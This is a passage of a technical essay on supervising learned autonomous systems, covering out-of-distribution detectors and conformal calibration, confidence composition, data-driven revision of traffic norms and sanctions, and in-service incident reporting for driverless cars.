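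Part of the problem is that softmax depends only on the differences between raw outputs. Outputs of 14, 11 and 10 also give 0.94, although all three are much larger. Hodge and colleagues describe detectors that take the size of the outputs into account by using the largest raw output, or an "energy" score based on the sum in the softmax formula. All of these scores require almost no extra computation because the network has already produced the raw outputs.

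Reconstruction error requires a second network, called an autoencoder, which compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it. Engineers train it on familiar images. The score is the squared difference between the original image z and the rebuilt image z′, added up over the pixels:

a = ‖z − z′‖².

*Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) uses a variational autoencoder, which encodes an image as a probability distribution over codes. The autoencoder can draw several codes from this distribution and rebuild the image from each, with small variations.

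This method assumes that an autoencoder rebuilds familiar scenes well and unfamiliar ones badly. Koutsoukos notes that variational autoencoders reproduce fine detail poorly, though much of it doesn't affect the perception network's output. He suggests weighting the reconstruction error by a saliency map, which marks the parts of the image that influenced that output. Running the autoencoder takes roughly as much computing as running the perception network. But the unweighted error doesn't depend on the perception network, so it's the only one of the four scores that fits Dario and colleagues' narrow definition of an out-of-distribution monitor.

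The third score measures distance between features, the numbers in a network's intermediate layers. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance,

d = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)),

where f is the list of features for the new input, μ is their average over familiar inputs, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the features vary and move together. Suppose one feature averages 10 with a standard deviation of 2, another averages 5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the two are uncorrelated. For a new input with features 14 and 5.5, the first is two standard deviations from its average and the second is five, so d = √(2² + 5²) ≈ 5.4. The second feature matters more, even though it moved by only half a unit.

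This calculation assumes that familiar inputs form a roughly bell-shaped cloud and that unfamiliar ones fall outside it. A new kind of object with a familiar shape and texture may fall inside the cloud, a problem that Hodge and colleagues call the feature gap. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) describes a related method that stores the patterns of neuron activation seen in training and checks for unknown patterns during operation.

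Using the existing network's features adds little computing. Alternatively, engineers can train a separate network to map familiar images close to a fixed central point, and use an image's distance from that point as its score. Koutsoukos calls this deep support vector data description (SVDD). Engineers must prevent the network from learning to map every image to the centre, which would make the score useless. Deep SVDD runs faster than his autoencoder method because it doesn't generate several rebuilt images.

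The fourth score is disagreement within an ensemble, a group of models trained separately for the same task. One measure is the variance of their answers. If four models each give a 0.5 probability that a shape is a pedestrian, the image itself may be ambiguous. If two answer 0.95 and two answer 0.05, the average is still 0.5, but the models have learned different things from the training data, which suggests that the data didn't determine the answer.

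Ensembles only work if the models make different mistakes. Models with the same data and design may all misidentify a strange object in the same way, so some researchers combine different designs. Running five models takes about five times as much computing as running one. A variant called Monte Carlo dropout requires training and storing only one network, which is run repeatedly with random neurons switched off. Hodge and colleagues judge both methods insufficient for most safety-critical uses during operation, but suitable for checking models before release and for systems with less demanding safety requirements.

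### From a score to a false-alarm rate

A reconstruction error of 37 is hard to interpret without knowing what errors are normal. Conformal anomaly detection compares the score with those of familiar inputs, and works with any of the four scores:

1. Engineers divide their familiar data into a training set and a calibration set, and build the detector without using the calibration set. For a detector of unfamiliar objects in airport images, Koutsoukos used 23,403 images for training and 5,841 for calibration.
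2. They compute the score of each calibration input, a₁ to aₙ.
3. During operation, the monitor computes the new input's score, a, and counts how many calibration scores are at least as high.
4. It converts the count into a p-value:

   p = (number of aᵢ ≥ a, plus 1) / (n + 1).

5. It raises an alarm if p is no greater than ε, the false-alarm rate that the engineers have chosen.

Suppose there are 999 calibration inputs, and 4 of them score at least as high as the new one. Then p = (4 + 1) / (999 + 1) = 0.005. With ε = 0.01, the monitor raises an alarm.

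For a familiar input, P(p ≤ ε) ≤ ε is guaranteed if the new input and the calibration inputs are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. The new input is then equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000 scores, so its chance of being in the top five is 5 in 1,000. Tied scores can only make false alarms rarer. The guarantee holds for any number of calibration inputs, and engineers don't need to know how the scores are distributed or how well the network performs.

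The formula adds 1 to the top and bottom because the new input is one of the 1,000. Koutsoukos leaves out the 1s and uses the plain fraction, which here would be 4/999. The difference is tiny for large calibration sets, but without the 1s, an input that scores higher than every calibration input has p = 0 and sets off an alarm however low the engineers set ε. With the 1s, the smallest possible p-value for n calibration inputs is 1/(n + 1), so a monitor with 999 calibration inputs would never raise an alarm if the engineers set the false-alarm rate below 0.1%.

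Christensen and colleagues use the same argument to set the threshold for their operating conditions. With 999 set-aside records and a 1% limit on wrongly excluding familiar conditions, the threshold would be the tenth-lowest affinity. In their synthetic tests with a 5% limit, the method excluded between 4.9% and 5.2% of new conditions that were actually familiar.

### What the guarantee leaves out

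The guarantee covers only false alarms. A monitor that gave every image a random score would satisfy it, with alarms on 1% of familiar images, but it would catch only 1% of unfamiliar ones. Detection depends on whether the score separates familiar images from unfamiliar ones, and calibration on familiar data cannot show that.

A p-value of 0.005 means that a familiar input would have a p-value this low at most 0.5% of the time. It doesn't mean that there is a 0.5% chance that the input is familiar, or a 99.5% chance that the network is wrong.

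The false-alarm rate is an average too. Suppose 90% of a taxi's driving is by day. A monitor that raises false alarms on 0.5% of daytime images and 5.5% of night-time images has an overall rate of 1%, but it's far less useful at night. Engineers could calibrate separately for day and night, but they would have less calibration data for each and would have to know in advance which differences mattered.

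A monitor that keeps to its promised false-alarm rate can still raise too many false alarms. With a camera that takes 20 images a second, a 1% rate allows an average of 12 false alarms a minute, so a practical monitor has to combine evidence from several images.

### Why video frames break the assumption

Successive video frames are not exchangeable, because each one looks almost the same as the one before. Suppose low sun makes a familiar street look slightly odd for five seconds. About 100 frames in a row may have p-values below 0.01. A monitor that treated the frames as independent would calculate the chance of this as 0.01¹⁰⁰, which would make it seem certain that something was wrong, though the taxi has met only one slightly unusual scene. Koutsoukos notes that a running measure of evidence against familiarity would keep growing for an ordinary sequence of time-correlated inputs.

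The calibration set can have the same problem. At 20 frames a second, 999 successive frames cover only 50 seconds of driving, and most frames from a different street will be unlike all of them. The guarantee can still hold for a single frame if every calibration frame comes from a different drive and the new drive is typical of those drives, but 999 calibration frames would then require 999 drives.

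Koutsoukos proposes two ways to avoid the problem. One uses a variational autoencoder to rebuild a single frame several times and computes a p-value for each version, so the monitor doesn't have to combine different frames. He treats these p-values as independent, which seems too strong an assumption. The rebuilt versions come from separate random draws, but they all start from the same frame, so if the autoencoder rebuilds a familiar frame poorly, every p-value will tend to be low.

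With SVDD, the monitor looks at a short window of recent frames and assumes that they differ mostly because of random noise. That assumption is more plausible for a fast camera on a slow vehicle than for a taxi turning a corner. Koutsoukos acknowledges that the p-values in the window may not be independent. In practice, both versions need an alarm threshold based on test data or a statistical test designed for evidence that arrives over time.

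### Combining confidence in several assumptions

Even a reliable alarm about one image doesn't show whether the whole vehicle is in danger. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, point out that it's unclear how much an unfamiliar image of a stop sign should reduce trust in a proof that a car will not collide. In their method, engineers prove the system safe under explicit assumptions, build a monitor that estimates the probability that each assumption holds, and combine these estimates according to the logic of the proof.

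Their example in an earlier position paper, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, in *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, is an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline on the sea floor and avoids obstacles. The proof of its safety depends on six assumptions:

- A1: the vehicle is in one of the starting states that the proof covers.
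- A2: it moves as the mathematical model predicts.
- A3: its estimate of the distance to an obstacle is accurate to within a stated error.
- A4: its estimates of the distance and direction to the pipeline are accurate to within stated errors.
- A5: it hasn't missed an obstacle.
- A6: it hasn't detected an obstacle that isn't there.

The proof never needs all of A1 to A6 at once. If the vehicle has detected no obstacle, the proof needs A1, A2, A4 and A5. If it has detected one, the proof needs A1, A2, A3, A4 and A6. (The formula in the paper swaps A5 and A6, but the explanation beside it supports this version.) Always requiring all six would make the vehicle's confidence unnecessarily low.

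Suppose it has detected no obstacle, and its monitors give confidences of 0.99 for A1, 0.95 for A2, 0.98 for A4 and 0.90 for A5. If the assumptions are independent, the chance that all four hold is 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.90 ≈ 0.83. They may not be independent, because murky water can affect several sonar readings at once. But if the individual figures are right, the chance that all four hold is between 0.82 and 0.90 however the assumptions are related.

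Ruchkin and colleagues also analyse a weighted average of the confidences. In this example an equally weighted average would be 0.955, which is higher than the confidence in two of the assumptions, even though all of them have to hold. If confidence in A5 fell to 0.10, the product would fall to about 0.09 but the average would still be about 0.76, so a serious problem could go unnoticed. The product is safer when one broken assumption is enough to invalidate the proof.

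Either method depends on well-calibrated monitors. Of all the moments when a monitor outputs 0.9, the assumption should hold in about 90%. Because overconfidence is more dangerous than excessive caution, Ruchkin and colleagues introduce a one-sided measure, the conservative calibration error:

CCE = max over p of [p − Pr(A | M = p)],

where M is the monitor's output and A is the event that the assumption holds. If an assumption holds in only 80% of the moments when its monitor outputs 0.9, the error is at least 0.1. If it holds in 95% of them, the monitor is too cautious at that output, which doesn't increase the error.

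A broken assumption doesn't always lead to an accident, so the true chance of staying safe may be higher than the combined confidence. To keep the two close, the proof has to cover most of the ways the system can behave safely. If engineers had proved an underwater vehicle safe only for perfect sensors, the monitor would find a broken assumption almost all the time. A more realistic model is harder to verify, so engineers have to balance realism against ease of verification. In two case studies, a simple car-control problem and the underwater vehicle, the combined monitors predicted safety violations better than the individual ones.

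A low combined confidence is not enough to choose a response. The vehicle might slow down in murky water but abandon the mission in a strong current. Ruchkin and colleagues therefore say that a response also requires identifying which assumption caused the drop, which they leave for later work.

### The detector's place in a safety argument

Safety engineers usually present their reasoning in a safety case, a structured argument with documented evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Hodge and colleagues give detectors of unfamiliar input a role throughout the safety case's development. Engineers first establish what the whole system must do to be safe, then what each learned component must do. They should also set numerical requirements for the detector, such as the share of unfamiliar inputs it must catch at a given false-alarm rate, because developers can't measure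 whether they have met a requirement for "a robust OOD detector".

While preparing the data, engineers can use detectors to find gaps in the data's coverage of the ODD and examples that don't belong. During training and testing, detectors can help identify regions where the component performs badly. Engineers can then collect more data or narrow the ODD. The detector's accuracy can also be a condition for release.

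Once the system is in service, the detector checks whether the assumptions behind the safety case still hold. An alarm about a single input might alert a person or start a fallback. But after a lasting change in the inputs, such as new road layouts, engineers may need to retrain both the component and the detector, and must then revise the ODD and the safety case to match.

Hodge and colleagues criticise researchers who treat "unfamiliar" and "unsafe" as the same thing. A system may handle an unfamiliar scene well, but its safety case can't guarantee this. A detector that is right 99% of the time isn't necessarily safe either, because it can still miss the one input that causes a crash. They add that most research is about how unfamiliar data affects a learned component, while the safety case has to show the effect on the whole system.

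A learned detector may fail on inputs unlike its training data. Christensen and colleagues therefore excluded neural detectors from their comparison, noting that such a detector would need its own assurance and another ODD. Their kernel method avoids the problem, but it works on measured quantities such as altitude and speed. For camera images, supporters of the second view have to rely mainly on learned scores. At best, they can test the detector separately, use several kinds of score, and prefer detectors that don't share the weaknesses of the component they monitor.

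### The test of adequacy

The second view requires the people responsible for a system to state the conditions in which its learned components have proved reliable, and to show that a monitor can detect when the system leaves those conditions. Their evidence should include the rates of both false alarms and missed detections, measured on data that represent actual operation, because a conformal guarantee covers only false alarms. They also have to show that alarms come early enough for the fallback to work, and that alarms coincide with the inputs on which the components become unreliable, because a monitor that detects unfamiliar inputs does not necessarily detect dangerous ones.

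## Third view: use data to correct the rules themselves

Supporters of the third view want the supervisor to find and change rules that fail even when every car obeys them, as in the San Francisco power cut. The first two views take the rules as given. A run-time monitor can enforce a speed limit, and a detector can check that a car is in familiar conditions, but neither can show that the limit itself is wrong.

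Dell'Anna developed this view in his dissertation and in papers with Mehdi Dastani, Fabiano Dalpiaz, Natasha Alechina and Brian Logan. He quotes the software researcher Lehman, who wrote that a program may be "formally correct but useless". Requirements can also go out of date. For instance, new regulations on CO₂ emissions may give a city an objective that its existing speed limits don't serve.

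### Agents that belong to other people

Dell'Anna studies multi-agent systems, in which many autonomous agents share an environment, such as a road used by driverless cars from several companies. Agents can join or leave at any time, and the authority that runs the road can't inspect or reprogram them. If the road becomes congested, the authority can instead revise the norms, which are the rules of behaviour that agents may obey or violate.

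An authority can enforce a norm by regimentation, which makes violations impossible (for example, by closing a road), or by sanctioning, which penalizes violations but leaves agents free to commit them. Sanctions respect the agents' autonomy. They also produce better data, because a supervisor that sees only obedience has little evidence of what would happen without the norm.

A norm is different from the objective it serves. A city wants fewer collisions, but it can't usefully forbid them, because they also depend on other drivers and the weather. It can forbid driving above 100 km/h and hope that this reduces collisions. The supervisor has to find out whether it does and, if not, decide whether to relax, tighten or replace the norm, and how much to change it.

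### Learning whether a norm helps

Dell’Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz, in *Runtime Norm Revision using Bayesian Networks*, describe a supervisor that learns this from records of the running system. A Bayesian network is a set of variables joined by arrows, with a table of probabilities showing how each variable depends on those that point to it. Theirs has three kinds of variable:

- Context variables describe conditions, such as day or night and normal or extreme weather.
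- Norm variables record whether agents obeyed or violated each norm, or whether it was disabled.
- Objective variables record whether the system met each objective.

Arrows run from contexts to norms and objectives, and from norms to objectives. The network can therefore give the probability of meeting an objective when agents obey a norm in a particular context.

Suppose the records cover 200 periods of night-time driving in extreme weather with a speed norm in force. The city met its objectives in 90 of the 120 periods when drivers obeyed the norm (75%), but in only 36 of the 80 when they violated it (45%). Obeying the norm seems to help in this context. The opposite might be true in normal daytime weather, and the supervisor could then drop the norm for those conditions and keep it for extreme weather at night.

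The tables grow exponentially with the number of norms. Five norms with three values each have 243 combinations, so the table for one objective could need 972 rows if there are four contexts. Dell’Anna and colleagues acknowledge that the network may become unmanageable for large sets of norms.

### Relaxing, tightening or replacing a norm

The designer sets a minimum probability of meeting the objectives. If the learned probability settles below it, the supervisor picks the context where failure is most likely and applies a decision rule to each norm:

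1. If the system is more likely to meet its objectives with the norm disabled than with it in force, disable or relax the norm.
2. Otherwise, if the system does better when agents violate the norm than when they obey it, relax the norm to permit the useful behaviour.
3. Otherwise, obedience helps. Work out whether agents were more likely to have been obeying or violating the norm when the system failed. If they were violating it, tighten or replace the norm. If they were obeying it, either leave it alone, since it may not be the cause, or tighten it.

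In the example, the city failed in 30 periods when the norm was obeyed and 44 when it was violated. Obeying the norm helps, and violation is the more likely explanation for failure, so the suggested revision under the rule is to tighten or replace the norm.

A second policy also uses the overall rate at which agents obey the norms. In one case, which includes the power cut, agents obey the norms but the system misses its objectives. The policy then relaxes any obeyed norm if violating it would do more good than obeying it. If there is none, it tightens or replaces the current norms. In the opposite case, agents ignore the norms and the system does well anyway, which suggests that some of the norms are unnecessary.

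Dell'Anna and colleagues tested both policies in a traffic simulation of the German city of Eichstätt. The objectives were to keep the average trip under 2.5 times the ideal duration and accidents below four a day. The norms specified which navigation service driverless cars should follow and whether junctions should use adaptive lights, fixed lights or priority signs. The simulated supervisor could choose among 84 configurations, each assigning a set of norms to every context.

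For the two easier targets, the policies needed on average 62% and 88% fewer revisions than searches that tried nearby configurations without using what the network had learned. For the hardest target, the policies needed about 72 revisions and the searches 77. The difference was small because the only two acceptable configurations were unlike the rest. Even those two achieved the objectives with an average probability of only 0.54, and the supervisor couldn't do better because it could only choose from the listed norms.

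### Changing the price of a violation

A tighter norm has no effect on agents who ignore it. *Runtime Revision of Sanctions in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Dell’Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz) therefore keeps the norms fixed and revises the sanctions. The supervisor combines the Bayesian network with an estimate of how much each type of agent would pay to violate a norm.

One of their simulated populations has four types of driver in equal numbers. The first will pay up to 2 units to violate a norm, the second will pay 1, and the other two will pay nothing. This gives an upper limit on violations at each sanction:

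| Sanction | Largest possible share of violators |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 25% |
| 3 | 0% |

The actual share may be lower, because a driver who is willing to pay for speeding can still be stuck behind a slower car.

The supervisor then needs to know how many violations it can tolerate. Let a be the probability of meeting the objectives when agents obey the norm, b the probability when they violate it, and v the probability of a violation. The overall probability is

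P = (1 − v)a + vb,

so changing v by Δv changes P by (b − a)Δv. To reach a target t, the supervisor needs

P + (b − a)Δv ≥ t.

Suppose a = 0.80, b = 0.60 and v = 0.40, so P = 0.72. To reach a target of 0.75, the supervisor needs −0.20 × Δv ≥ 0.03, so it must cut violations by at least 15 percentage points, from 40% to 25% or less. According to the table, a sanction of 2 is enough.

If b is greater than a, the same calculation gives a higher target for violations and usually a lower sanction. A sanction of 3 would make everyone obey, but that only helps if obedience serves the objectives.

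Dell'Anna and colleagues compared six strategies of this kind on a simulated two-lane ring road, with norms on speed and following distance. The objectives were short lap times and few stationary cars. They ran 12 experiments with different norms and mixes of drivers, each with 256 possible configurations of sanctions. The most reliable strategy calculated the changes for both norms together and averaged at most about 12 revisions in any experiment. In the hardest experiment, only 3 of the 256 configurations were acceptable, and trying configurations at random without repeats would take about 63 revisions on average. When acceptable configurations were common, this strategy had no clear advantage over the other five.

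These results assume that the supervisor correctly estimates what drivers will pay. Dell'Anna and colleagues suggest that agents could declare their preferences before joining or that the supervisor could infer them from behaviour. Declarations might be unreliable, because an owner who understates what it would pay may get a lower sanction. The supervisor could then set the sanction too low to work. Letting wealthy owners buy the right to speed may also be unfair.

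### A norm as a classifier

Both of these methods start from norms that people have already written. In *Data-Driven Revision of Conditional Norms in Multi-Agent Systems*, Dell’Anna, Alechina and colleagues (2022) generate new norms from execution traces, which are records of the successive states an agent passes through.

They work with conditional prohibitions, which have three parts:

- C, the condition that brings the prohibition into force
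- P, the prohibited state
- D, the deadline at which the prohibition ends

A trace s₁, s₂, …, sₘ violates the norm (C, P, D) if C is true at some state sᵢ, P is true at some state sⱼ with j ≥ i, and D is not true at any state from sᵢ to sⱼ.

The main example is a highway norm that forbids cars from exceeding 70 km/h from kilometre 2 to kilometre 7. C is "a car has reached kilometre 2", P is "its speed is above 70 km/h", and D is "it has reached kilometre 7". A car that drives at 90 km/h in kilometre 4 violates the norm, but one that doesn't exceed 70 km/h until kilometre 8 does not.

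A separate evaluator labels each trace as positive or negative, depending on whether the trip served the system's objectives. The evaluator can be a person or a program, and the method that revises the norms receives only its labels. The norm also classifies each trace as compliant or violating. A perfectly aligned norm would permit every positive trace and forbid every negative one.

Suppose the objectives are to finish the 10 km within seven and a half minutes and to keep emissions below a limit, and four cars make these trips:

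| Trip | Label | 70 km/h norm | Name for the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 70 km/h from km 2 to km 7, 110 km/h elsewhere | Positive | Compliant | True positive |
| 2. Like trip 1, but 140 km/h in km 8 and 9, with excessive emissions | Negative | Compliant | False positive |
| 3. 85 km/h throughout, with low emissions | Positive | Violating | False negative |
| 4. 130 km/h throughout, with excessive emissions | Negative | Violating | True negative |

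Here "positive" means acceptable, so a false positive is harmful behaviour that the norm allows. In most discussions of monitors, a false positive is a false alarm. The equivalent of a false alarm here is trip 3, a harmless trip that the norm forbids.

The norm gets two of the four trips right. A norm that forbade cars from exceeding 120 km/h from kilometre 2 until kilometre 10 would get all four right. It would permit trips 1 and 3 and forbid trips 2 and 4, even though it doesn't mention emissions.

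### Searching for a better norm

Checking how well a norm fits the data is easy, because a program only has to read each trace once. Finding a norm that fits perfectly is much harder. Each of the norm's three parts can combine many recorded facts about vehicle position, speed and type, and 20 such facts can form more than a million combinations. The choices also interact, since a change that catches one harmful trip may forbid several good ones.

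Dell'Anna and colleagues showed in earlier work that deciding whether a perfectly aligned norm exists is NP-complete. The large number of candidates alone wouldn't prove that the problem is hard, because there might be a shortcut. Solutions to an NP-complete problem are quick to check, but nobody knows an efficient method that finds them in every case. An efficient method for one such problem would also solve all the others, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

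The 2022 method therefore looks for a better norm instead of a perfect one. It first generates candidates by making parts of the current norm more or less specific. Adding a condition with "and" makes a part more specific, as in "has reached kilometre 2 and is a car", and adding one with "or" makes it less specific.

Weakening a norm means forbidding less. The program can narrow the condition so the norm applies in fewer cases, narrow the prohibited state (such as by raising the speed limit), or bring the deadline forward. Strengthening does the reverse. Alteration can mix the two, as in the example, where the new norm has a higher speed limit but stays in force longer.

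The program builds these changes from facts in the traces. To weaken a norm, it uses traces that violate the norm, taking facts from the states where the norm came into force, where the violation happened, and in between. To strengthen a norm, it uses compliant traces. For example, if cars speed before the norm comes into force or after it ends, facts from those states can help extend it. The program limits the number of combinations of facts it tries, so it may miss the best norm.

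It then selects the candidate with the highest accuracy, which is the number of true positives and true negatives divided by the number of traces. Dell'Anna and colleagues give an example with six good trips and six harmful ones. One candidate forbids one good trip and allows two harmful ones, so its accuracy is 75%. Another forbids four good trips but allows no harmful ones, so its accuracy is about 67%.

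The first candidate scores higher on accuracy because accuracy counts both kinds of error equally. The second candidate is better if allowing a harmful trip is more than one and a half times as bad as forbidding a good one. For this reason, Dell'Anna and colleagues don't prescribe a particular measure, but somebody still has to decide how bad each error is.

### The highway experiment

Dell'Anna and colleagues tested the method in 100 simulations of a 10 km highway. Each simulation had a randomly chosen speed norm and a random mix of 1,500 cars and trucks. Three-quarters of the vehicles always obeyed the norm and the rest ignored it. The evaluator labelled a trip as positive if it took less than 450 seconds and the vehicle's CO₂ emissions never reached 100 grams a second.

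| | Mean accuracy | Mean accuracy with a random candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Original norms | 54% | – |
| After weakening | 56% | 52% |
| After strengthening | 75% | 51% |
| After alteration | 78% | 51% |

The gain came from using the labels to choose among candidates, since picking one at random produced no improvement on average (last column). Weakening achieved little because most of the original norms were already too weak.

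The original norms also had a low mean accuracy, almost the same as that of a norm that forbade nothing. Such a norm would have scored 52.5%, because on average 52.5% of trips were positive. In at least one simulation, nearly every trip was negative, so a norm could score well there by forbidding almost everything.

In another test, the simulations had a speed norm and a distance norm. Revising each separately reduced the average number of negative trips that both norms allowed from 688 to 207 out of 1,500, but it also reduced the number of positive trips that both allowed from 690 to 641. When the program chose the two norms together, they allowed 355 negative trips, more than the separately revised norms did, and 695 positive trips, slightly more than the original pair. Norms that work well alone can therefore forbid too much when combined.

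A norm may also fit the trips in the data without working on others. When the program revised norms using three-quarters of each simulation's trips, mean accuracy on the remaining quarter rose from 53% to 78%. This test was fairly easy because those trips came from the same traffic under the same original norm. On separate traffic with no norm in force, accuracy rose only from 50% to 59%. The paper's conclusion gives the average improvements as about 30% on the given data and 13% on unseen traces. These figures don't match the more detailed results, but both sets show a smaller gain when the traffic changes.

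These tests measured how well the revised norms sorted trips that had already happened. None ran traffic under those norms, so they don't show whether the norms would produce better trips. Dell'Anna and colleagues describe a case where sorting past trips better may not improve future ones. If a very low speed limit causes a traffic jam, every driver obeys it and every trip is too slow. The program then has only compliant, negative traces, so it can only propose stricter norms, even though the right response may be to raise the limit.

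They suggest collecting data under different norms, or with none, and repeating the revision as new data arrive. They also planned to combine the method with their earlier supervisor, which does observe what happens after each revision.

### Correlation and cause

The traffic jam is an example of a wider problem. The supervisor learns which behaviour accompanies success, but revising the rules well requires identifying which behaviour causes success.

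Suppose a speed norm has no effect on whether a city meets its travel-time objective. The city meets the objective in 90% of periods with light traffic and 30% with heavy traffic. Drivers obey the norm in 80 out of 100 heavy periods, because they can't go any faster, but in only 20 out of 100 light ones. The city then meets its objective in 42% of the periods when drivers obey and 78% of those when they don't. A supervisor that ignored traffic levels would wrongly conclude that obeying the norm makes the city less likely to meet its objective, and would relax the norm.

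The Bayesian network can avoid this mistake by treating traffic as a context, as the ring-road version does. But this only works for recorded conditions, so roadworks just beyond the monitored stretch could cause the same error.

Supporters can reply that the network-based supervisor also tests its conclusions by putting the new norms into force and searching further if they don't work. Such a test gives better evidence than passive observation, though something else may change at the same time as the norm. The 2022 experiment has no such check, and Dell'Anna and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove a revision correct without knowing the causes.

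The available facts also limit which norms can be learned. CO₂ emissions depend on acceleration as well as speed, so a norm that mentions only speed may never match the labels perfectly. In the school-bus case, a program could have learned that Waymo's cars should wait while the stop arm was out, but only if the traces recorded the arm.

### When the labels are wrong

The method assumes the evaluator's labels are correct. That is reasonable for travel time, which can be measured for a single trip, but a traffic jam is a property of the whole road. An evaluator could label every trip during a jam as negative, even though most of the drivers did nothing to cause it.

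Dell'Anna and colleagues expect the method to tolerate some of this noise. If the same behaviour appears ten times but only once during a jam, a norm against it will correctly forbid one trace and wrongly forbid nine, so the program will probably choose another norm. This helps with occasional errors but not consistent ones. If the evaluator never counts near misses with cyclists, the program may choose a norm that makes them more common, and its measured accuracy will still go up.

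Rare, serious harm has little effect on accuracy, even when the labels are right. A trip that takes 451 seconds and a trip that kills someone are both labeled negative. Among 1,500 traces, allowing the fatal trip reduces accuracy by less than 0.07 percentage points. A supervisor concerned with safety would need to weight the traces by severity or rule out some norms altogether.

### Learning on a live road

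All three papers tested their methods in simulated traffic, where a bad norm harms nobody. On a real road, each unsuccessful revision would affect people until the supervisor had enough data to reject it. In the Eichstätt simulation, the supervisor measured the objectives once a day, so the 72 revisions for the hardest target would have taken at least 72 days, and probably much longer because the probabilities have to settle before each revision.

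An authority could search in simulation first and try only the most promising norms on the road. It could also use the first view's methods to keep the search within proven limits. A supervisor might then be allowed to adjust speed limits or routes, but never the minimum braking distance. The first precaution depends on the simulator being realistic, and the second on engineers having identified the dangerous norms in advance.

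Both network-based papers also assume that agents keep behaving in the same way. This may be roughly true of human traffic, which may change slowly, but a company can change how its whole fleet drives with one software release, as Waymo did before the school-bus incidents. The supervisor's probabilities would then describe how the old software drove. It would need to detect the change and start learning again, possibly with norms that do not suit the new software.

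### The test of adequacy

The third view requires a supervisor to detect when a system is missing its objectives even though agents obey the norms, and to identify which norm is failing and in which conditions. The people responsible must state the objectives separately from the norms, explain how they judge outcomes, and say how much worse it is to allow harm than to forbid harmless behaviour. They must also show that the revised norms improve outcomes once in force, based on data that was not used to choose them. Finally, they must show that nobody faces unacceptable risks while the supervisor is learning.

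## Fourth view: judge the system by its record in service

Dell'Anna's program could find norms that sorted past trips well, but only real traffic could show whether those norms improved later trips. Supporters of the fourth view judge every method of supervision by the harm and rule-breaking that occur in real use, and they treat proofs, detector scores and simulations only as predictions of those outcomes. For them, adequate supervision means recording what goes wrong, finding out why, and correcting it promptly.

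US vehicle regulation already works largely this way. According to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta* (2025), NHTSA doesn't approve new vehicle technology in advance. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet the agency's standards, and the agency investigates possible defects once the vehicles are on the road.

Judging a system by its record in service exposes the public to risk while the record builds up. Supporters can reply that some faults appear only in service, however long the testing lasts, so the practical aim is to catch them before anyone is hurt. To do that, they have to count faults that haven't injured anyone as well as those that have.

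### What to count, and how each count misleads

Crashes are the most direct measure of harm. A company divides its crashes by the miles driven and compares the result with the crash rate of human drivers, but the two counts have to cover the same kind of event. A company may have to report a scraped bumper that a human driver would never mention to the police. Researchers therefore prefer outcomes that are less likely to go unreported, such as injuries and airbag deployments.

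Even an injury count leaves out a lot. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near her school in Santa Monica after she ran out from behind a double-parked SUV. She had minor injuries. Waymo said that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, and that by its own model an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). A crash count would record one injured pedestrian at either speed. NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the car had been cautious enough for a school at drop-off time, which can't be determined from a crash count.

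A disengagement happens when a test car's software hands control back to its safety driver, or when the driver takes over. California collected these counts from test fleets for years, and journalists used them to rank companies. A company can improve its figure by testing on easier roads. It can also tell its drivers to intervene less, which makes testing more dangerous. The measure doesn't apply to driverless taxis, which have no safety driver. For them, the nearest equivalents are requests for remote assistance and cars that get stuck.

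Near misses, such as hard braking or a very small gap to a cyclist, are much more common than crashes, so they can reveal a problem sooner. But the car's own sensors and software usually produce the record, so if the car never detects the cyclist, it won't record a near miss.

Traffic violations can occur without anyone being in danger, but the number recorded depends heavily on who is watching. Austin's school district put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. A district without cameras could have the same problem but no recorded violations.

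UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, ties such counts to the safety case through safety performance indicators. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, attached to a particular claim. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim no longer holds, and engineers have to correct the system or the argument even if nobody was hurt.

Suppose a company claims that its taxis stay stopped while a school bus's stop arm is out, with at most one failure per 10,000 stopped buses. If the taxis meet 40,000 stopped buses in a month and pass 12 of them, the failure rate is 3 per 10,000 and the claim is false. The same 12 events would look negligible if the company reported them as a rate per mile over 8 million miles of driving.

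However, somebody has to think of the claim first, and the count has to come from a source that can detect the failure. A taxi that doesn't recognise a school bus may leave it out of both the number of buses met and the number passed.

### What companies have to report

In the US, NHTSA's Standing General Order 2021-01 covers crashes in which an automated driving system was in use at the time or within the previous 30 seconds. As amended in June 2025, the order gives companies five days to report a crash in which someone is killed or taken to hospital, an airbag goes off, or a pedestrian or cyclist is hit. Companies report less serious crashes monthly.

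A company can comply with the order without reporting that its taxi drove past a stopped school bus, as long as there was no crash. NHTSA can ask about such events once it has opened an investigation. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) required Waymo to supply video of school-bus incidents that were not reportable under the order. A company that doesn't answer such a request fully and on time risks penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

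California's oversight covers more than crashes. Since July 2026, a state law has allowed police to issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule.

UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, requires manufacturers to monitor safety-relevant incidents after vehicles go on sale, report critical ones to the authority that approved the vehicle, and update vehicles to close any safety gap. Collecting safety data from vehicles already in public use is called in-service monitoring.

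The EU AI Act places similar duties on providers of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 72 requires the provider to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing data on the system's performance throughout its life. Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to the national authorities, usually within 15 days of learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

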